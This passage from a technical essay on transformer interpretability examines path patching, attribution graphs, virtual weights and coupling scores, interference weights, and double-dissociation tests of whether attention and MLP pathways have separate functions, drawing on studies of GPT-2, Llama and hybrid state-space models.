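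The mixture is explicit in Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, which treats MLPs as components of the circuit. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a good answer is a number above 32. In the comparison text, the first year ended in "01". An MLP that received the comparison signal would therefore favour years after 01, many of which are wrong for the original prompt.

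The MLPs in the last four layers had most of the direct effect on the answer. But an MLP can't get the start year from earlier in the sentence, so Hanna and colleagues looked for what these MLPs depended on. To measure what an attention block contributed through one MLP, they patched both the path from that MLP to the output and the path that continues through the next MLP. Patching only one would have left the original signal on the other.

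They found a few attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs raise the probability of later years. The main paths therefore go from an attention head through one or more MLPs to the output, although weaker connections run directly from heads to the output.

To check the circuit, they gave the model the comparison text everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The score, which was the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones, fell only from 81.7% to 72.7%. When they gave the comparison text to the circuit and the original text to everything else, the score was −36.6%. This is good evidence for a pathway with its own function, but the pathway is not a type of block.

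Path patching can also show that an accepted account describes a real pathway but leaves out others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. They used the original text on the paths in that explanation and random text on every other path into the two induction heads. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than treating these heads as irrelevant, the explanation scored 28.2%. Adding more paths raised the score to 73.5%. Some of the new paths let the heads match several preceding tokens instead of one, and others let one head copy repeated words without any match.

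### Attribution graphs and other recent methods

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace paths between features instead of whole blocks. They first train a replacement for the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement reproduces the model's activations exactly. They then hold the corrections, the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors fixed. This makes the input to each feature an exact sum over earlier nodes, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

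$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ sums all the linear routes from the source to the target, through attention heads and skip connections. A single edge in an attribution graph therefore combines multiple paths, many of them through attention, while the features stand in for MLP computation. Most longer paths in such a graph involve both attention and MLP computation.

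In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for $36 + 59$, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for the final 6, the features on the last-digit path weakened, those for the size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the size paths and left the last-digit path mostly intact. These look like separate pathways in a shared stream, and both kinds use attention and MLPs.

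The check couldn't detect one path influencing another by changing where a head attends, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed when they suppressed features. The graphs have the same limitation. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues' analysis of attention scores, described earlier, was meant to address this problem.

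The number of steps in a path also depends on the replacement. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement trained separately for each layer gives a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while one whose features write to many layers collapses them into layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the collapse could hide steps the original model takes.

Other recent methods hold different things fixed, or hold nothing fixed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) uses a single run, without patching or a replacement model, to look for the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which part of the network, at a given size, best approximates the full output. It reports that a small part, mostly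 in early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's output distribution. But a part that approximates the output well may not follow the paths that the full model relies on.

Path patching is still used. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, made it 60–93% faster by first discarding heads that seemed irrelevant. They patch only attention heads, so their method can't find the MLPs that, according to Hanna and colleagues, do the comparison in the greater-than task. Their circuits also depend on thresholds for how large an effect must be to count. On a task about computer code, a set of heads chosen by another method performed better than the path-patching circuit while sharing fewer of its heads. Andersen and colleagues conclude that the path-patching circuit may not be the only one.

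### How the comparison text and the task affect the result

Replacing the information on a path with information from a second input can have an effect only if the two inputs differ in something the path carries. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows this in a transformer whose inputs contain three quantities, $N$, $B$ and $D$. Researchers replaced the information passing from the position of $D$'s ones digit to the output. The model's answer moved towards the second input's answer only if the two inputs differed in $D$. If they differed only in $N$ or $B$, the path seemed to do nothing.

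Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar dependence in GPT-2 small. After a prompt such as "The organization estimates that 50-", the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number as read by one head reduced this to 82.5%, while substituting a different number left it at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, information that is lost when noise is added but not when another number is substituted.

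Two studies of the same task can therefore reach different conclusions about a head without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues' comparison sentences changed all the names. Andersen and colleagues changed only the repeated name, so that John and Mary go to the store and Alex buys the drink. A head that copies "Mary" loses the name itself in the first comparison. In the second, it loses only the clue that "John" is the wrong answer.

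A path's function can also differ between tasks. In the circuit for names, the outputs of induction heads signal the position of the first "John", whereas researchers originally identified such heads because they copy the next token.

Testing paths one at a time can also mislead. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes the aim of path patching as finding out whether the information on a path is *necessary* for the output. But redundant paths, like redundant blocks, can all contribute to the output without any one of them being necessary. Conversely, if two paths cancel each other out, changing either one alone affects the output, but changing both does not.

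### Inputs that no text produces

Suppose the small network only receives 0 or 1. Its MLP then reads 0 or 2, because attention doubles the stream. But testing the path through attention and then the MLP gives the MLP a 1 from the original embedding and a 0 from the comparison run's attention. The MLP reads their sum, 1, which no real input produces.

This can create an effect from nothing. Replace the MLP with one that computes

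$$M(z) = \max(0,\, 1 - |z - 1|)$$

It writes 0 when it reads 0 or 2, so it does nothing on either real input. In the path test it reads 1 and writes 1, raising the output from 2 to 3. Path patching would measure an effect of +1 for a mechanism the network never uses.

Removing a component can also put a model in an unnatural state, and *Represented Is Not Computed* gives this as a reason to prefer patching. Patching in activations from a similar text probably keeps most activations closer to normal. But a component can still receive an unnatural combination of activations from two different texts, even if each is normal by itself.

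Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce the problem by using the same comparison text for all the paths they change. If three identical components feed into an average and all three change, a real text could produce the resulting average. This doesn't help where a changed path meets an unchanged one, which happens at almost every block the path enters when a test changes only one path.

### The identification problem in statistics

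Avin and colleagues discuss a related problem in medicine. AZT, a drug for AIDS, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. We would have to set it to its value with AZT on the direct route, and to its value without AZT on the route through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

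They prove that no set of experiments can determine such an effect without further assumptions. Their proof rests on an example with a treatment, a yes-or-no result and three equally common types of person:

| Type | First world: untreated → treated | Second world: untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No → yes | Yes → yes |
| 2 | Yes → no | Yes → no |
| 3 | Yes → no | No → no |

In both worlds, two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people have the result "yes", so any trial would give the same results in both. But the treatment changes everyone's result in the first world and only a third of people's results in the second. The path-specific effect depends on this difference, which trials can't measure because no one can be observed both treated and untreated. Statisticians therefore add assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026),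 for example, relies on certain variables being independent across counterfactual worlds.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the effect of a single path is identifiable only if each edge leaving the treatment carries a single value. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. Single-path tests in transformers routinely break the single-value rule. In the test of the path through attention and then the MLP, attention uses the comparison input when it writes to the MLP and the original input when it writes to the output.

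In a network, a researcher can still calculate the effect by running the same weights on both texts and saving what every component does in each case. This amounts to seeing the same patient with and without the drug. The researcher can observe everything in the network and needs no assumption about other worlds.

Even with full access to the model, researchers have to decide which quantity to call the effect of the path. Statisticians don't all agree on this even for a known causal graph. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes a different definition, under which a recanting witness causes no difficulty. One could calculate either quantity exactly for a transformer, but they are suited to different questions. Splitting the signals can help show what one block passes to another, even if the resulting state is artificial. It isn't needed for predicting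 how the model will respond to a different text, because a different text changes the signals on all the paths together.

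## Separate subspaces within one stream

Path patching shows whether one component affects another on particular texts. Sometimes we can answer part of this question in advance by examining the weights, because a component can respond only to what its weights pick up from the stream. The weights can therefore help us distinguish what a component does depend on from what it only could depend on.

The weights through which a transformer component reads the stream act like hormone receptors, determining which signals affect it. Blood carries thyroid-stimulating hormone from the pituitary gland past every organ, including the kidneys, but the hormone acts mainly on the thyroid because thyroid cells have receptors that fit it.

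### Virtual weights

Suppose an earlier component computes some numbers $u$ and adds $Wu$ to the stream, and a later component reads the stream through a matrix $R$. If $x$ is everything else in the stream, the later component receives

$$R(x + Wu) = Rx + (RW)\,u$$

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of $RW$ virtual weights, because they link the two components as if they were directly connected. (Hewitt's objection to calling the stream linear doesn't affect this formula, because the objection concerns how later blocks respond to a change and the formula covers a single step.) A head reads through query, key and value matrices, so it has three sets of incoming virtual weights, one for each kind of composition.

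Take a stream of three numbers and a head that writes only along $(1, 0, 0)$. A neuron that reads along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ has a virtual weight of 0.6 from this head, and a neuron that reads along $(0, 0, 1)$ has a virtual weight of 0. If the head writes 5, the first neuron's input rises by 3 and the second neuron's input stays the same.

If $RW = 0$, no value of $u$ changes what the later component reads, so the earlier component has no direct linear influence on it. $RW$ is zero exactly when every direction the earlier component can write is at right angles to every direction the later one reads. The earlier component could still influence the later one indirectly, if a third component reads what the earlier one wrote and writes a version of it in a direction the later one reads.

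Readers can separate two signals even if the signals aren't at right angles. If one component writes along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(1, 1)$, a reader along $(1, -1)$ receives only the first signal and a reader along $(0, 1)$ receives only the second. But readers can perfectly separate at most $d$ signals this way in a stream of $d$ numbers.

Transformers have far more components that write to the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and a 768-dimensional stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that at the midpoint of a 50-layer model, there are typically about 100 times as many neurons in the earlier layers as the stream has dimensions, and as many again in the later layers. The usual explanation of how this can work is superposition, in which a model stores more signals than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

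Signals stored in superposition interfere with each other. Two random directions in a stream of 768 numbers typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$, so a component reading one signal also picks up about 3.6% of another. If $k$ other signals of equal size are present in random directions, their combined interference is typically around $\sqrt{k/768}$ of the wanted signal, which is 10% for 8 signals and 36% for 100. Superposition therefore works best when few signals are active at once. A neuron with a threshold can also remove small amounts of interference completely.

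### The coupling coefficient

To compare connections between components of different kinds, one can divide the size of $RW$ by the sizes of $R$ and $W$:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Elhage and colleagues introduced this measure for pairs of heads and called it the composition score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* extends it to neurons, the embedding and the unembedding under the name coupling coefficient. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads.

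$C$ is 0 exactly when $RW = 0$. It is 1 only if the writer and the reader both use the same single direction. If either the writer or the reader is rotated at random, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, so the chance level of $C$ is about 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

A high $C$ means that a reader is tuned to a particular writer, but $C$ does not measure how much information gets through. Suppose a reader copies the whole stream, so that $R$ is the identity matrix. It receives everything any writer adds, but $\lVert RW \rVert = \lVert W \rVert$ and $\lVert R \rVert = \sqrt{d}$, so $C$ is exactly at the chance level. Only $C = 0$ rules out a direct connection.

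### Heads, neurons and whole blocks

A head in GPT-2 small reads at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions through each of its query, key and value matrices, and a neuron reads only one, so either can easily miss what another component wrote. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can write to disjoint subspaces and so not interact.

This doesn't carry over to a whole MLP block. A block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, four times the number of dimensions in the stream, so their reading directions can cover practically all of it, except the one dimension that normalisation removes by subtracting the mean. If they do, $RW = 0$ requires $W = 0$ outside that dimension, and at least one neuron receives whatever an attention block writes there. Separate subspaces are therefore a reasonable way to distinguish heads and neurons, but a poor one for distinguishing attention blocks from MLP blocks.

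The outputs of attention and MLP blocks also overlap. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions each kind of output effectively uses, with a measure that is lower when a few directions dominate. Attention outputs used about 60% of the stream's dimensions and MLP outputs about 90%. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing that output. For the MLP output, the same recovery required keeping 95.3%.

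Attention therefore writes to a smaller part of the stream than the MLP does. But their subspaces can't be separate, because attention's fills 39.1% of the stream and the MLP's fills 95.3%. They must share at least 34.4% of the stream, which is nearly nine tenths of the attention subspace.

An MLP may need only a small part of the stream it can read, at least in a small model with a narrow task. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional stream to add two numbers modulo 97. Once the models had learned the general rule, 8 to 13 directions of each weight matrix the study examined, including the MLP's input matrix, were enough to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values.

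But this narrowing can't have separated the MLP from attention. The model gives its answer at the position of the equals sign, and the two numbers reach that position only through attention. So the few directions the MLP needs must include some that attention writes.

### How normalisation connects perpendicular directions

Even $RW = 0$ doesn't guarantee complete independence, because the size of the whole stream affects every reader. Many recent models normalise the vector by dividing it by its root mean square. If a stream of two numbers is $(0, 2)$, its root mean square is $\sqrt{(0 + 4)/2} = 1.41$, and the second number becomes $2/1.41 = 1.41$. If a component then adds 3 to the first number, the root mean square of $(3, 2)$ is $\sqrt{13/2} = 2.55$, and the second number becomes $2/2.55 = 0.78$. A neuron that reads only the second number loses almost half its input, even though the component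 changed only the first.

The effect is large here because the added vector is longer than the original. If a component adds a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the stream, every normalised value falls by only 0.5%. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* points out that the scaling can't change the ranking of the connections into a reader, although it makes the strength of a chain of connections vary from text to text. Through normalisation, a writer can scale all of a reader's inputs together, but it can't send the reader specific content.

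### Narrow channels between attention heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for separate channels in GPT-2 small, using the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They focused on the four heads they call inhibition heads, which reduce a name mover's attention to the repeated name. The composition score of whole heads was nearly useless for finding channels, because pairs of heads that earlier work had shown to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

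They then split each head's matrix with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of components that each read one direction and write one direction:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Component $i$ reads along $v_i$, writes along $u_i$ and has strength $s_i$. Scoring components separately made the connections between heads much clearer. In one inhibition head, one component's score with a name mover was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

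To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring component of one head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though in one of the four heads it had little effect. When they kept only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only each head's strongest component (largest $s_i$), it fell to 0.04.

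So the head doesn't write most strongly in the direction that matters for this task. This probably helps explain why the whole-head score failed, since $C$ gives strong directions the most weight.

The channel carries a simple signal. Merullo and colleagues could make the name mover avoid either the first name or the second, whichever names they were, by scaling a single component up or down. A narrow channel also has limited capacity. In another task, the prompt listed items to buy, then repeated all but one, and the model had to supply the missing item. Three components from the inhibition heads formed a three-dimensional space in which different regions made the name mover attend to different items. With nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the components to the region for the right item raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%, which suggests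 that the unaided model doesn't use the space very well.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that the signals between heads in this circuit are very often concentrated in a few such components. But Merullo and colleagues found no standout component in the connection they examined between a previous-token head and an induction head, so not every connection between heads is this narrow. Their evidence also covers only attention heads, so it shows that model components sharing a stream can have fairly private channels but doesn't show that attention and MLPs do.

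### Mapping every possible connection

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* computes $C$ for every pair of components, including neurons, where one can pass information to the other. It covers seven models, and GPT-2 small has about 633 million such pairs. Between 70% and 89% of the connections between heads, depending on the model, were more than two standard deviations from chance. In untrained models, only 2–3% were that far from chance in either direction.

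In GPT-2 small, 65% of the value connections between heads were below chance, meaning weaker than random directions would make them, and 25% were stronger. In Pythia-160m, the share of value connections below chance grew from 7% after a thousand training steps to 63% at the end of training. Some separation is expected by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but training evidently adds to it. It is not known why this happens to value connections in particular.

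The author then selected 1,051 unusually strong connections between heads in GPT-2 small and used a standard algorithm to group the heads by these connections. One of the five groups had 30 heads, including the five that behaved most like induction heads. To test this group, the author gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. The author ablated heads by replacing what they carried with its average.

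| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying ability lost | Lost with random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other heads in the group, without induction heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Both of the above | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

This is impressive for a group selected using weights alone. It also shows why one shouldn't judge connections individually. The previous-token head has the highest key-side score of any head feeding the induction heads, but ablating it alone reduces copying ability by only 1.9%. Ablating it together with the 24 other heads reduces copying ability by 72.9%, far more than the two separate losses combined. Presumably some of those heads are redundant, so a connection can be strong and in use without being necessary.

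In GPT-2 medium, ablating a group of 47 heads removed 93.4% of copying ability, compared with 2.0% for random heads. The evidence for a separate channel is weaker in two other models. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads from the same layers did nearly as much damage as ablating the group. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to count as a separate channel. The ablated group was chosen because it contained the induction heads, and the functions of the other groups weren't tested.

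### Two directions that copying needs

The same paper looks for the parts of the stream that copying depends on. The author found the ten directions that heads, the embedding and the unembedding use most overall, and kept the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token itself. Deleting these two directions before every layer and before the final unembedding destroyed 82–96% of copying ability in six models. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. (The author left out GPT-Neo, in which random deletions destroyed 60–98%.)

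However, the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by between 1.3 and 9.7 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). The smallest rise divides the typical probability of the right token by almost 4, and the largest divides it by about 16,000. Much of the model's other behaviour therefore needs this subspace too, so it looks more like a part of the stream that many functions share than a private channel for copying.

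### Connections between heads and neurons

The map also shows that four of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small were each among the three heads in its own layer with the weakest connections from MLP neurons. Based on the geometry alone, one would expect copying to depend very little on MLPs.

Ablating the 100 neurons with the strongest combined connections into the five induction heads removed less than 1% of copying ability. Ablating the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, while ablating random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. In Pythia-160m the figures were 37.1% and 5.1%, but the loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.42 nats, so some of that effect may be general damage.

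The dependence is real but spread over hundreds of neurons, each with a small effect. Attention is also probably more independent in copying than in most tasks. Nobody has yet used the map in this way on a task such as factual recall, where MLPs contribute more.

Neurons also connect to each other. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs have a cosine of at least 0.5 between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads, and chance would produce essentially none. On ordinary text, these pairs' activations had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests the model uses many of these connections, although two neurons could also be correlated because they respond to the same input.

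### Interference weights

The map treats an unusually strong alignment as a sign of a real connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives reasons for caution. It studies the one-layer model described earlier, in which only the sum of the three paths favours the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE". Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output tokens. This turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into one with about 331 million virtual weights.

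Superposition leaves some of these weights irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues call them interference weights, and the one from "IN" to "utions", described earlier, is an example. They measured a virtual weight's *effectiveness* by estimating how much the model's output probabilities would change without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Its *helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, which is negative if the weight does harm. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place.

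Large weights aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, and they were helpful. But size alone doesn't show whether a weight is helpful or misleading.

When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of virtual weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. So most of the connections that the weights make possible hardly affect what this model does.

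Keeping 30% of the virtual weights still leaves about 99 million, 34 times the original model's parameter count. Cutting them to 1%, roughly the original count, did serious damage. In a random sample, nearly half the weights were helpful on average, most of them only slightly. Removing interference therefore doesn't split the model into a few isolated channels. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser picture, which seems possible, but nobody has found such features for this model.

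### From a possible connection to a used one

Even if most virtual weights matter so little, geometry is still somewhat useful for predicting which components affect which others. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations between their values for a true statement and a matching false one, and measured how the contributions of later neurons and parts of attention heads changed.

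They also computed, from the weights alone, how well each later component's reading direction aligned with what these neurons write. Across 81 components, the rank correlation between alignment and measured response was 0.73, ranging from 0.55 to 0.82 in individual models. The weights were therefore enough to rank the later components fairly well by response. The alignment score has no sign, so it couldn't predict whether a component would reinforce or oppose the verdict. Of the 68 components with a clear response, 16 reinforced the signal and 52 opposed it.

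Even this may overstate how well geometry generally identifies the connections a model actually uses. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the 81 components are far from a random sample. Alignment also tracked each component's total effect on the verdict about as well as it tracked the component's response to the chosen neurons, so it may partly identify components that matter for judging truth, regardless of what feeds them.

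Measuring how much of a signal arrives doesn't show how much the answer depends on it either. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines a design with the kind of weighted mixture described earlier, where each source's share can be read directly. In the MLP blocks, the largest source supplied 60% of the mixture on average, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.25. The original embedding had less than half that share, but removing it lowered the log-probability by 6.38.

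To show that a model uses a channel, one has to remove what travels along it and see what changes. Franco and colleagues do this to trace why a head attends to a token. They look for a small subspace, and a small set of earlier components writing to it, whose removal from the stream would stop the head from attending to that token. Because their method works on one prompt at a time, it can show that a head uses a channel but not that the head never does. Only the weights can show that a head never uses a channel, and only when $RW = 0$. Even then, the result covers only direct influence and ignores normalisation.

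## Showing that two functions come apart

Almost no two components of a transformer are completely independent. Normalisation alone links almost every pair that shares a stream, and many pairs have stronger links. But a shared stream rules out separate pathways only if separate pathways must not affect each other at all. By that standard, few living things or machines would have separate parts either. Researchers in other fields use weaker standards for systems whose parts all affect one another to some extent.

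### Weaker standards from other fields

Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, they soon even out among the cubicles in each room but take much longer to even out between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on something like their average temperature, not on each cubicle's.

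The analogy with Simon's systems is loose, because a transformer runs through a fixed number of layers instead of settling over time. Still, normalisation links components much as Simon describes, through a single number that summarises the whole stream. By this standard, two heads can be separate parts even if one slightly rescales the other's input.

In *Causal Concepts in Biology* (2021), Lauren Ross describes a biological pathway as a fixed sequence of causal steps along which one can follow the flow of a material or signal. Descriptions of pathways omit much of the detail of each step. On this account, separate pathways can share a medium. Glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, for example, both process glucose in the fluid of the same cell. They share an early intermediate, and products of the pentose phosphate pathway can re-enter glycolysis. Biochemists still count them as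 two pathways because their reactions and main products differ.

The routes that path patching finds are pathways in roughly this sense. Double dissociation, a method from neuropsychology, can be used to show that a route also has its own function. In a double dissociation, damage to A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to B does the reverse. In a well-known example, the patient K.F. could repeat back only one or two digits but had normal long-term memory, while H.M. could repeat digits about normally but formed hardly any new lasting memories.

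A dissociation in one direction is weaker evidence than one in both directions, because one task may be harder than the other. If any brain damage affects arithmetic before it affects colour naming, a patient who can name colours but can't add hasn't necessarily lost a part of the brain specific to arithmetic. Finding another patient who can add but can't name colours makes this explanation much less likely.

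But a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two parts. David Plaut, in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), damaged an artificial neural network that pronounced words through their meanings. Some damage impaired concrete words more, and some impaired abstract words more, although the network had no separate component for either. Equal amounts of damage could also have quite different effects, so it is risky to rely on single cases.

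Van Orden, Pennington and Stone object in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001) that researchers must already assume separate parts exist in order to decide which patients are pure cases. If a patient doesn't fit, researchers can look for a purer case or propose another part, so the method may never produce evidence against the assumption.

Some of these problems are easier to handle in a transformer. Researchers can damage the same model as often as they like and compare the results with damage to random components. They can choose the components using one set of tasks and test them on another. They can also remove A, B or both from the same model, which neuropsychologists can almost never do.

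### Removing each part and then both

Let $E(S)$ be the amount by which a task score falls when we remove the set of components $S$. For each task,

$$\text{interaction} = E(A \text{ and } B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

The interaction is zero if the damage from the two removals adds up. It is positive if A and B are partly redundant, because removing only one then understates what it does. It is negative if they depend on each other, because the first removal leaves less for the second to break.

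A reasonable standard is that A and B have separate functions if removing A harms mainly task 1, removing B harms mainly task 2, and the interaction is small on both tasks compared with these main effects. This combines a double dissociation with something like near-decomposability. Here is an invented example that passes, in points lost from a score of 90:

| Invented example that passes | Task 1 | Task 2 |
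|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 60 | 3 |
| Remove B | 4 | 55 |
| Remove both | 66 | 60 |
| Interaction | 2 | 2 |

The next example, also invented, fails:

| Invented example that fails | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 30 | 2 |
| Remove B | 3 | 28 |
| Remove both | 85 | 80 |
| Interaction | 52 | 50 |

In the failing example, B can do much of what A does on task 1. Removing B lowers performance on task 1 by 55 points when A has already been removed, compared with 3 points when A is intact. This overlap doesn't show up when only one of them is removed, so the single removals look like a good double dissociation.

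Whether the two parts appear to interact depends on the scale. Suppose accuracy starts at 80%, removing either part halves it, and removing both leaves 20%. In percentage points, the effects are 40, 40 and 60, so the interaction is −20. If we count halvings instead, the effects are 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is zero. It's best to choose the scale in advance and to avoid scores so close to zero or chance that further damage can't lower them much.

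A single overall score isn't enough either, because it measures how much a pathway matters but not what it does. For example, Kerce and Fox found that removing one of the two streams in their model raised the loss by 36%, while removing the other raised it by 9.5%.

The test can also miss a real division of labour. When attention delivers the first half of a word and an MLP combines it with the second half, removing either block ruins the result. The interaction on that task is large and negative, and there is no dissociation. To separate the two jobs, one would need a task that only requires delivering information and another that only requires combining it.

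### Retrieval in hybrid models

Some language models have state-space layers in place of most attention layers. State-space layers carry a running summary of the text forward instead of accessing earlier positions directly. Both kinds of layer use the same residual stream.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested three of these hybrids: two sizes of RecurrentGemma, and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They asked the models to find a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, hidden at ten depths in texts of ten lengths, up to 4,096 tokens. Every model scored 0% when all its attention heads were switched off while it wrote its answer. Giving the models the text and the question twice, a technique meant to help state-space layers, made no difference.

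In Jamba, five of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15%, were enough for near-perfect retrieval. (The paper is inconsistent on this point, since in one passage accuracy drops to zero at six heads.) The method keeps whichever heads have the most sharply focused attention at the time, so the five are not a fixed retrieval component, and different heads may perform retrieval at different steps.

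Michalak and Abreu's result is at most a single dissociation, though they describe it as "complete functional segregation". They removed attention but not the state-space layers, so they can't show that retrieval survives damage to those layers while some other ability fails.

Even in one direction, the dissociation is incomplete. Without attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but about 42 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Michalak and Abreu suggest that harder tasks need retrieval, which is plausible, especially since the MMLU prompts contained five worked examples and the GLUE prompts contained none. But the drop would also make sense if attention did more than retrieval. Keeping five heads per layer cut the MMLU loss to about six points, though the GLUE loss was 9.1 points, slightly worse than with no attention.

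A more targeted experiment on the smaller RecurrentGemma gives better evidence about what attention does here. The intact model scored 50.3%. Setting only the attention weights on the hidden sentence to zero while the model wrote its answer reduced the score to 3.7%, while setting all the other attention weights to zero raised it to 85.7%. Retrieval therefore depends on attending to the sentence itself, not just on a general contribution that attention makes to the stream.

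The missing half of the double dissociation would be hard to demonstrate. State-space layers outnumber attention layers in all three models, and a model without them might be unable to write any sentence, including the hidden one. A less demanding measure, such as whether the attention heads still find the right sentence, might work better.

### Two routes for copying

People can read a word by sounding it out or by recognising it as a whole. One patient who had lost the ability to sound words out read "canary" as "parrot". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for a similar division among the attention heads that copy text.

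They took each head's output from a prompt with a repeated passage and patched it into a prompt where the passage didn't repeat. They classed heads that raised the probability of the next random token as token heads. To find concept heads, they used words of several tokens, patched each head's output at the position just before the word, and measured the probability of the word's *second* token one position later. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying information about the whole word.

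They then ablated the top-ranked heads of each kind, replacing their outputs with averages. The tasks used lists of ten words, which the model had to copy, translate, or match with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, the results were close to a double dissociation:

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Impaired | Mostly intact |
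| Copying nonsense | Intact | Fails |
| Copying English words | Intact | Intact |

After Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied word for word. With the same number ablated, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop more compactly. They chose the heads by patching and tested them by ablation on different tasks, so they didn't simply pick the heads that gave the pattern they wanted.

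The interaction would be most informative for copying English words. Feucht and colleagues believe that either route can do this, which would explain why neither ablation matters on its own. But the single ablations would give the same results if some third mechanism copied English words. If Feucht and colleagues are right, ablating both groups together should do a lot of damage, and the interaction should be large and positive. For translation and for copying nonsense, the interaction should be small if the two routes are separate.

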